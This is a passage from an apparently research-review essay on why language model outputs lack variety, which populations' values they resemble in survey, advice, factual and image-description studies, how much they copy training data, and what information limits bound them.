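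The lack of human answers matters most for the original paper's main example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. A two-dimensional plot of the responses appeared to show two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 such responses from the original models, and found rivers in 90.2 per cent of them. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 per cent and was one of many rare comparisons. This corrects the claim that there were two main groups, but it hardly shows that the models are varied. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity. If most people would write the same metaphor, the models would be reproducing a human habit, and the metaphor's frequency in the training data would be enough to explain their responses.

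The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* makes more cautious claims than the one that Schaeffer and colleagues quote. The plot's caption now describes "two visually prominent regions" instead of "two primary clusters", and the paper now states that unrelated responses are "not a matched baseline". It still describes the effect as pronounced, but says that it does not establish the cause, which could be shared training data, text from other models or similar post-training. The study did not test base models, which would have helped to distinguish between these causes.

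### Prompts that restore variety

*Artificial Hivemind* originally concluded that developers needed to change how they train models, because min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, had barely helped. Min-p discards tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a reanalysis of human ratings found no evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure shows little about other methods. The current version of the paper treats changes to training as one part of the solution.

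Rewording the request helps more. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five alternatives. One alternative told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid whatever most models would write. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the two strongest, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of classifiable responses to about 35 per cent. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4, which could have been due to chance, and more responses could not be classified. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

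Zhang and colleagues measured quality as well as variety. Their method, *verbalized sampling*, asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They reason that a model whose outputs have narrowed gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Human ratings also improved by 25.7 per cent, and larger models gained more than smaller ones.

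But this method recovers the variety of the corpus. In the test with US states, success meant matching how often people write about each state, which is not the same as how many people live there. For A and B, a perfect recovery would bring the rate of "yes" back from 89 per cent to 74, still 24 points above the population's.

Asking in more than one language can draw on other parts of the corpus. In the mythology study, Chelombitko and colleagues asked each question in English and in a language associated with the tradition. Counting a name as found if either version produced it gave 36 per cent more names than the better language alone. English worked much better for Greek and Egyptian myths, while Finnish and Chinese worked slightly better for Finnish and Chinese myths. The answers in the two languages often disagree, so someone has to be able to recognise the right one.

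Murthy and colleagues told models to answer as particular people, each with a race, gender, home town, age and job. This added less variety to the answers than putting an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or even a scrambled one, before the question. The unrelated sentences made the answers less predictable but gave the model no information about how real people differ.

### Training for variety

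Developers can also change what post-training rewards. According to *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a method called DARLING adds a learned measure of variety to the reward, and DivPO trains models to prefer answers that are both good and rare. A third approach, by Slocum and colleagues, changes the cost of moving away from the base model. The formula for preference training shows why this could work. The cost term −β D(π‖π_base) is the sum of two parts:

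β H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_base(y)

The first part, the entropy H(π), rewards variety. The second rewards answers that the base model considers likely. Ordinary preference training gives both the same weight. If developers instead use a weight η for the first and λ for the second, the solution with a typicality bonus becomes

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^((λ + α)/η) · exp(r_true(y)/η)

With α and λ both at 0.1, setting η to 0.1 gives an exponent of 2, and "yes" gets 89 per cent. Raising η to 0.2 lowers the exponent to 1 and returns "yes" to 74 per cent. The larger η also reduces the effect of differences in merit, so the model will give poor answers more often. Raising η further would, like a high temperature, flatten the distribution towards equal shares rather than towards what people think.

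The chat format can also make answers less varied. Developers train assistants on conversations in a fixed template, with markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers make a model's stories and other open-ended answers more alike, even at high temperatures. Some of the lost variety may therefore come from the format of the training examples rather than their content.

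Tuning separate modules for different groups can also make answers more varied. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared OpinionGPT, which has such modules, with a model that received only a description of the group in its prompt. The paper counted how many of 193 survey questions each model answered the same way every time. Across ten groups, including liberals and people in the Middle East, the prompted model averaged about 10 such questions, the same as a model given no description. OpinionGPT averaged 2.5. The count measures only whether a group's simulated members ever disagree, so a module could do well on it and still get the group's opinions wrong.

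## Which populations the outputs resemble

Post-training and sampling usually leave an assistant with a narrower range of answers than its corpus contained. To find out whose answers remain, researchers have given models opinion surveys, asked them for advice and facts, and had them describe photographs. In most of these studies, the default outputs most resemble the answers of people in rich Western countries. Some studies also find that the outputs don't closely match anyone's answers, and critics doubt that survey answers reveal anything stable about a model.

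### Giving a survey to a model

In the standard method, researchers ask a model the questions from a survey, usually many times each, and convert the replies into an average or a set of percentages. They then calculate how far these are from the answers people gave in each country. The World Values Survey works well for this because its questions are the same in every country.

Comparing averages can hide large differences. Suppose that half the people in a country choose 1 on a four-point scale and half choose 4, while a model answers 2 half the time and 3 half the time. Both averages are 2.5. Some researchers therefore compare whole distributions with the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of percentages into the other. With K ordered options, the version scaled to run from 0 to 1 is

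W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)| / (K − 1)

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of people and of model answers at or below option k, and k runs from 1 to K − 1. In the example, W is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.33.

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues compared one of OpenAI's GPT models with 94,278 people in 65 nations. They drew 1,000 answers from the model to each question and kept 262 survey variables after cleaning the data. For each nation, they calculated how closely the model's average answers followed the national averages across these variables. They then compared this similarity with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, which covered 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, so people in nations culturally further from the United States tended to give answers less like the model's.

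The model's outputs were most similar to the populations of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar.

Two tests that did not ask for opinions gave similar results. In one, the model picked the two most closely related of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, which is in the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other test, the model listed ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". Like people in WEIRD societies, it favoured personal characteristics over family and social roles.

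Atari and colleagues summarize their explanation as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". They add to the stochastic parrots critique by calling the models "a peculiar species of parrots". They did not examine or change any training data, so their explanation is an inference.

A less quoted finding of the same paper is that the model was an outlier among human groups. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey to its main statistical dimensions, the model was close to Western countries on the first two but stood apart from the human populations on the third and fourth. The correlation of −0.70 can't show this, because it reflects only which nations are relatively closer to the model, and a model far from every population would still be closer to some than to others.

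The correlation may also reflect wealth as much as Western culture. Similarity to the model correlated at 0.85 with both income per person and the UN's Human Development Index. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) separated the five parts of "WEIRD" by comparing the older model GPT-3.5 Instruct with people in 64 countries and territories on 47 questions. National income was the strongest predictor of a good match. Being Western also made a difference, though the effect was barely statistically significant, and the other three parts added nothing detectable. The model matched Russia and East Asia relatively well.

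Qi and colleagues then tested whether internet use could explain the pattern. A country's internet freedom explained part of it, but the share of its people online did not. This agrees with the evidence on corpora, where internet access explains only a little of the imbalance. However, this kind of statistical analysis cannot show what was in the training data.

Other early studies ranked countries similarly. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that an Anthropic assistant's answers were closer to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries than to those of people elsewhere. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) tested five GPT models and found that their answers most resembled those of English-speaking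 and Protestant European countries.

American companies built all these models, so the results could reflect the developers' country. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, therefore compared ten American models with ten Chinese ones. They used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, and a questionnaire of 36 statements about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. They adjusted for some people and models tending to give higher ratings than others, then scored similarity from −1 to 1.

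The Chinese models, like the American ones, answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. That comparison excludes five models that refused some of the questions, such as the one on abortion. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that prompts in Chinese produce answers more favourable to China, because those prompts concerned politics and these concern personal morality.

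### Naming a country in the prompt

Researchers can also tell a model to answer as someone from a particular country, which is called *cultural prompting*. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that when Tao and colleagues tried it, the answers moved closer to people's in some countries but did not improve or got worse in others. In Qi and colleagues' study, naming the country improved the match slightly and reduced, but did not remove, the advantage of rich and Western countries. Haslett and colleagues found that assigning the model the matching nationality raised similarity on the World Values Survey questions by 0.04, from an average of about 0.43. Using the matching language had about the same effect.

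A model may represent each country only vaguely. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every cultural scale, unlike the survey results for the same countries. Scores near the middle will look accurate for any country that happens to be average, so a close match for one country is weak evidence that the model represents that country well.

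Changing the language of a question can change a model's answers a lot without making them more accurate. Han and Liu, in *AI Bias*, gave 260 World Values Survey questions to four models in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped more by language than by model. But Durmus and colleagues had already found that translating a question into a language did not necessarily make a model's answer most similar to the opinions of its speakers.

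In a related experiment, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues asked several versions of GPT how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate statements about six moral values, then compared the estimates with the ratings of 90,802 people (*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026, as reported by Dolan, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, 2026). The models overestimated overall moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate the importance of care and underestimate that of purity. Using local languages did not remove the bias against non-Western countries.

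Part of the error in overall concern could come from rating habits. If people in one country use the top of a five-point scale more freely than people in another, they will appear more morally concerned, and a model's estimates could miss this difference even if they reflected people's morals accurately. Rating habits would not explain why the models' estimates for care and purity were wrong in opposite directions. The participants answered online, so they probably had better internet access and more education than most of their compatriots. People offline may differ even more from the models' estimates.

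### Advice, facts and street scenes

Few users ask an assistant to rate divorce on a ten-point scale, so newer studies use more ordinary requests. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, presented as coming from users from ten countries. In one dilemma, a woman's husband and both their families want her to leave her job. In another, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents at home. Some prompts named the user's country and some were in a local language. Two other language models scored the 840 responses from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with benchmarks from the World Values Survey.

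On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmarks. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the benchmark, by 0.43 points. The audit attributes this to outdated stereotypes of the Japanese as group-minded. However, the advice for Japan was not unusual, averaging about 3.7 compared with 3.9 for Nigeria. The gaps differ mainly because the benchmark was about 4.1 for Japan and 2.1 for Nigeria.

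Those benchmarks are unreliable because the audit misidentifies four of the five survey questions it used. The table compares the audit's descriptions of the questions with the data files of the World Values Survey (2024) for the United States and the World Values Survey (2023) for Germany, and with the question lists in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) and *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024).

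| Survey question | Subject according to the audit | Actual subject |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| 45 | Attitudes to divorce | Greater respect for authority |
| 71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
| 75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

These four questions supply the benchmarks for eight of the ten dilemmas. Japan's very high benchmark for arranged marriage, for example, reflects what Japanese people think about respect for authority. The scaling also looks wrong, because by the method the audit describes, China's score of 1.00 on question 71 would mean that every Chinese respondent reported a great deal of confidence in the government. The gaps of 0.76, 1.85 and −0.43 points therefore can't be used to measure how far the advice departs from local values.

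The advice scores do not depend on the benchmarks. Responses to English questions that named no country scored 4.23 on average. When users wrote in English and named one of the other nine countries, the average fell to 3.71, ranging from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany. The models therefore adjusted their advice, but it came close to the balanced score of 3 only for India. The two scoring models were given each user's country, which could have influenced the scores, but an accidental check suggests that it had little effect. Nigerian users who named no country sent exactly the same English text as American users, and the responses scored 4.17 for the Nigerian users and 4.23 for the American users.

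The dilemmas are a bigger problem because most describe someone who already wants the individualist option ("I do not want to give up my career"). Nobody asked people in the ten countries what they would advise, and someone in Lagos might well tell the woman to keep her job.

Facts that differ from country to country avoid this difficulty, because each country has a correct answer. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, wrote 44 questions, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, without saying which country they meant. They translated the questions into 12 languages, collected the answers for 49 countries and regions, and tested 32 models. Since countries sometimes share an answer by coincidence, they measured the American bias as

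B = P(observed) − P(expected)

where P(observed) is how often a model's response includes the American answer. P(expected) is how often that answer would be correct for a country picked at random from those where people speak the language. For languages other than English, the observed rate averaged 50 per cent and the expected rate 26, which gives a bias of 24 points. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

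The 50 per cent exaggerates how often users get the wrong country's answer. A response that lists the drinking age in five countries counts as including the American one, while the expected rate assumes a single country. In 17.5 per cent of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one unprompted. In 6.5 per cent, it replaced the local answer with the American one, so users who asked in their own language got another country's law or phone number.

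Countries that share a language were not favoured equally. Answers in Spanish favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador, and answers in French favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Post-trained models had a stronger American bias than their base versions but treated countries with the same language more evenly. Both changes might be partly because post-trained models give longer answers that mention more countries. The preferred foreign country also depends on the subject. In CROQ's open questions about culture, Japan came up more often than the United States.

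Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, had three models describe photographs of 3,000 street scenes from around the world, first with a neutral prompt and then with prompts to take the perspective of one of seven regions. They measured the distance between the embeddings of the neutral and regional descriptions. The neutral descriptions were closer to those for Europe and Northern America (a distance of 0.134) than to those for the other regions (0.174 on average).

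Oceania was among the furthest regions, at 0.180, even though it includes Australia and New Zealand. The models may have associated the name with Pacific islands, because a finer division of the world gave a result that is easier to interpret, with Northern America and Western Europe closest. This part of the study compares a model's default with its own version of a regional perspective, which may be a stereotype. The comparison is evidence about what the model treats as normal, but not about how people in Lagos or Lima would describe a street.

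### Question order and answer format

If trivial changes to a question alter a model's answers, a survey may measure the wording more than the model. Khan and colleagues tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 180 four-option questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

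They found similar instability in a simulated hiring task, where models compared cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier claims about those judgements "cannot be upheld".

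The answer options a study offers can determine whether it finds a preference. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. The model again favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" every time when it was given one. Its forced choices still indicate what it would do when it has to choose, but they are poor evidence of a general preference.

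These problems weaken some findings more than others. Atari and colleagues compared the same set of model answers with every nation, so an error in one answer affects all the comparisons. The error favours a particular nation only if it moves the answer towards that nation's average, and over 262 questions many of these shifts should cancel out. Their ranking of nations is therefore fairly reliable, particularly since studies with other models, questions and formats have produced similar rankings. Haslett and colleagues' result is somewhat less reliable, because they used far fewer questions and the twenty models could share biases in how they answer on numbered scales.

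The finding that the model is an outlier is more vulnerable, because random errors push its answers away from everyone's. A claim about two countries that depends on one question in one format should carry almost no weight. The objection mostly doesn't apply to *Location Not Found* and the street descriptions, since neither gave the models a list of options, but other questions or prompts could change the size of the effects.

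Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who survey models register their methods in advance, as social scientists often do, and look for ways their own results could fail before publishing them. They do not argue that such surveys are fundamentally invalid.

### Whether the outputs match any population

A model's answers can be stable without matching those of any particular group of people. Boelaert and colleagues call this problem "machine bias". *Population Fidelity* (2026) summarises their finding that models misrepresent populations, favouring different demographic groups in ways that vary arbitrarily by model and topic. A resemblance to Americans could therefore result from the researchers' choice of model and questions.

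A test of 25 recent models by *The Economist* gives this view some support. According to Tunguz (2026), most of the models' answers to the World Values Survey put a high value on self-expression and individualism. The models' answers were far from those of most countries, but they also differed widely from one another. DeepSeek R1 answered much like GPT-4o but not like its own successor, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

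Khan and colleagues measured those departures after prompting models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. When the prompt was a written instruction, the distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. When an optimisation program tuned the prompts on examples of real answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. On this measure, another country's average answers were still closer to a country's opinions than the answers of a model prompted to imitate it.

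Some of this distance is unavoidable, because national averages differ less than individuals do. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country and 50 per cent in another answer yes to a question. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the two averages are 0.1 apart. But each person has to answer 0 or 1, so even a typical citizen of the first country is at least 0.4 from its average. An assistant that gives nearly the same answer every time resembles one person interviewed repeatedly, so it would look like an outlier among nations, as any one person would.

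A fairer test compares models with the range of individual people's answers. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) compares eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with 5,171 adults on a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the models scored below people on all four scales, though Claude Opus 5 was close to the human average on three. The models also differed less from one another than people do.

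Lopez-Sola and colleagues also compared a base version of Llama 3.1 with its post-trained version. The base model was within the usual human range on three scales and just below it on the fourth, but post-training moved it below the range on goodness, safety and aliveness. Post-training may therefore explain much of why assistants don't match any population, although this comparison covers only one pair of models. Post-training may not be the source of the Western tilt, however. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) describes how an early GPT-3 model, before extensive fine-tuning, could replace or invert the values in a text along predictable cultural lines.

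The machine bias objection therefore rules out treating a model as a typical American, but models' outputs still resemble some countries' populations more than others. If the errors were entirely arbitrary, different studies would not keep finding the United States and Western Europe among the closest matches.

### What a national average leaves out

A country's average also represents its culture poorly. If communities A and B from the earlier example, which say "yes" 80 and 20 per cent of the time, made up a country in equal numbers, a model that said "yes" half the time would match the country's average but neither community.

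Haslett and colleagues ran into this problem with the moral values questionnaire. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so the study's method would count even the Chinese average as slightly American. The researchers therefore compared the models with the Chinese average, and all 20 leaned substantially further towards Americans. Measuring only the models would still have exaggerated this tilt.

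A match on a few values is also weak evidence of a match on the rest. Khan and colleagues sorted 65 countries into groups with similar scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the result was close to chance, both for the human data and for models prompted to represent the countries. A model whose answers match a country's on individualism may therefore differ on hierarchy or tradition.

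An average can hide a lot of variety even within one small region, as the street scenes illustrate. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' descriptions of 1,000 photographs from Geograph, a volunteer project that documents Britain and Ireland, with the descriptions that contributors had written. The human descriptions varied more, with an average distance of 0.734 from their common centre, compared with 0.391 to 0.418 for the models' descriptions. The contributors also used a wider range of word pairs and were much less positive. Prompting the models to take a British perspective brought their descriptions closer to the human ones by at most 0.016.

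Some of this difference comes from the task, since the volunteer contributors wrote for their own reasons and the models all followed one instruction. A contributor might mention who used to own the corner shop, which no model could infer from the photograph.

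## In what sense outputs are bounded by the corpus

A language model's outputs can carry no more information about a population than the model has received, which can include much more than its pretraining corpus. Critics often say that outputs are bounded by the training data. They may mean this limit, but they may also mean that outputs repeat the corpus or cannot contain an idea it lacks. Most output does not repeat the corpus, and in 2026 models produced mathematical results that nobody had written down.

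### How much of the output is copied

For *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave ordinary writing tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, then searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches. Depending on the model, 7 to 15 per cent of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in the web text. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and some matches were stock phrases. About 2.5 per cent of the generated texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000.

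The models' encyclopaedia entries overlapped with the web by more than 27 per cent on average, and their stories by much less. The models copied more than people did. At least half of the human texts contained no 50-character match, although some film reviewers had plagiarised so heavily that they raised the human average for reviews above 7 per cent. The search covered only public pages up to March 2022, and the models date from 2024, so the true rates are probably higher.

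A search for identical strings misses paraphrases. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) therefore used embeddings to search the complete training corpora of two families of small open models for the passages closest in meaning to the models' outputs. They had the models continue 1,210 human-written documents. SmolLM's continuations were about as close to its corpus as new human writing was, and those of its successor, SmolLM2, were slightly closer. Both models' outputs were closer to their training text when they had no document to continue. Larger models may behave differently, but these results fit Bender's account, in which outputs remix the training data rather than repeat it.

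### Ideas that nobody had written down

A new sentence can express an old idea, so low rates of copying do not settle whether models can go beyond the ideas in their corpus. Mathematics is a clearer test because mathematicians can usually tell whether anyone has proved a result before.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates the problem with nine dots, which give eight such pairs when arranged in a line and twelve in a three-by-three grid. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

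OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models, a general-purpose model not built for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. One can derive Erdős's grid from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances.

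A group of mathematicians including Alon and Bloom checked the proof and published a simplified version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation of the argument into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The translation assumes only two earlier published results without proving them.

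Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew the proof's tools. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician OpenAI consulted, said that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model had not credited. But the conclusion was new, and it contradicted what most experts believed. If the model had simply followed the majority view in its corpus, it would have concluded that Erdős was right. Even if models only combine existing ideas, the same is true of much human mathematics.

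A second result, two months later, concerned polynomial maps and did not depend on connecting two fields. A polynomial map moves each point in space to a new point using a formula built from sums and products of the coordinates. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space near any point. The Jacobian conjecture held that any polynomial map with such a determinant can be undone by another polynomial map.

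Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map that violates the conjecture in three dimensions:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle. The two-dimensional case remains open.

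The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes a few minutes to check, but finding it was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao calculates that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to vanish at once. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* contrasts this result with the unit distance proof, since the difficulty here seems to have been searching an enormous space of possible maps.

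A couple of days later, Cook (2026) asked Claude, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. A model could help derive the result, but its answer to a plain question still reflected what people had written before the discovery.

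Models can go beyond their corpus in mathematics because the corpus already contains the definitions, and the definitions determine the answer. A model can try thousands of candidate answers and reject the wrong ones by calculation. Games are similar because their rules determine which positions win. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) cites AlphaZero, a program that learned from the rules alone to play chess better than any human. But people's habits and opinions don't follow from definitions or rules, so a model can't use calculation to reject a wrong guess about what people in a certain village eat for breakfast.

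### Two worlds with the same corpus

If the members of community B have written nothing and nobody has written about them, two possible worlds could differ only in the share of members who answer yes to a certain question, 20 per cent in one and 90 per cent in the other. Both worlds produce the same corpus, so the same training program with the same random numbers produces the same model. If the model estimates B's rate at 55 per cent, it is wrong by 35 points in either world. Any other estimate is wrong by more than that in one of them. A model with ten times as many parameters would still be identical in both worlds.

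The general form of this argument is the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Let W be the truth about a population, X the data and Y a model's output. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two worlds are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about which of them is real. The corpus removes none of it, so the model's outputs can't remove any either, however many a user collects.

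The theorem's main condition is that W can influence Y only through X. Random numbers used in training or sampling do not violate it, because they are unrelated to B. The condition fails if a developer who has lived among B's members corrects the model's answers and X does not include those corrections. The inequality therefore limits an output by all the information that went into it, from the pretraining data to the user's prompt.

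The two mathematical results do not contradict the theorem, because the Jacobian conjecture is false in every possible world. Someone with unlimited time could work that out from the definitions, so by Shannon's measure the counterexample adds no information. Finzi and colleagues argue that this makes the measure misleading for real observers, who have limited time and can learn a great deal from a calculation someone else has already done. They propose "epiplexity", a measure of the structure that such an observer can extract from data. Computation can produce more of this structure, but it cannot determine which of the two worlds contains the real B.

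A model can give a skewed default answer even when the corpus contains the correct information. In the earlier example, the corpus recorded B's 20 per cent rate accurately, and a suitable prompt could recover it even though the default answer was 74 per cent. The inequality matters more when B has written very little. If only 100 randomly chosen members of B had recorded their answers, even a perfect reader's estimate of a true 20 per cent rate would have a standard error of 4 points. If B's writers hold different opinions from its other members, the reader would also need evidence of that difference from outside the corpus.

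*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the same theorem to numerical records that a model knows only from descriptions in prose. The model cannot recover anything about a record that a perfect reader could not recover from its description, even with more parameters or computing time. A user can supply the missing information by pasting the record itself into the prompt. The paper argues that the model would still bring habits learned from prose to the numbers. That may be true, but it concerns how well the model uses information it now has.

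### Where further information can come from

In the two-worlds argument, nobody had written about B. In practice outsiders often have, and their text provides information about B to the extent that it would have been different if B had been different. A visitor's count of the shops open on a Sunday provides some information, but travel writers who would call B's members hospitable in either world provide none about hospitality, however often they repeat it.

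People born blind show how much a person can learn from other people's descriptions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews evidence that what people born blind know about animals' appearance, which they learn from language, mostly agrees with what sighted people know. The two groups differ most on colour. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to text containing words and the relations among them but not the perceptions behind the words. Reporting bias about colours probably also contributes.

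A model can also infer things about people who are not in its training data, based on their resemblance to others. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested whether models could infer American voters' race from information that included their names. Accuracy was 84.5 per cent for people who had registered by 2010 and 81.8 per cent for people who first registered in 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models cannot have memorised the newer registrations, so they must have applied general associations between names and race. Such associations fail for people whose names are unusual for their group.

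*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a similar result for opinions. A language model trained only on published statistics learned how the answers of groups within European countries differ from their country's overall answer. It did better than a statistical model, including on questions it had not been trained on. The author sells a product based on the model and has not released its weights, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

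This kind of inference works when B resembles the groups that the model knows. If people in neighbouring communities say yes between 15 and 25 per cent of the time, 20 per cent is a sensible guess for B. But if B's rate is actually 90 per cent, the same reasoning gives a confident answer that is wrong by 70 points, and the error can't be detected from the data. The inference is therefore least reliable when B is most unusual, which is when a researcher studying B's differences most needs it.

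A model can have good average accuracy and still miss the differences between demographic groups. *Population Fidelity* found that a prediction that ignores these differences can score well. It therefore rescales each model's accuracy so that this baseline scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. In an invented example, if the baseline's accuracy were 0.90 and a model's were 0.92, the model's rescaled score would be 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

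Post-training feedback adds information when raters know something that the corpus lacks or gets wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that base models reproduce errors from their training text and that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A rater from B could correct a false statement about B, but a rater who knows nothing about B can judge only whether it sounds plausible. A rater's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so such comparisons are better suited to correcting a widespread error than to describing how a community lives.

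In *retrieval*, a program takes a user's question, searches a collection of documents or the web, and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues tested this in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), using multiple-choice questions about everyday life in ten countries. When they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, it chose Real Madrid. The correct option was "coffee", which refers to the club Ethiopian Coffee. With web search the model got this right, and its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia rose from 60.3 to 74.2 per cent.

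Search also made the model more likely to stereotype. For example, when asked the nationality of someone described only as "a fighter", it chose the stereotypical nationality more often with search, though the correct answer was that it was unsure. In a third test, nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the model's stories were. Search made no detectable difference to the ratings, partly because the model sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues distinguish knowing facts about a culture from writing like someone who has lived in it, and search improved only the knowledge of facts.

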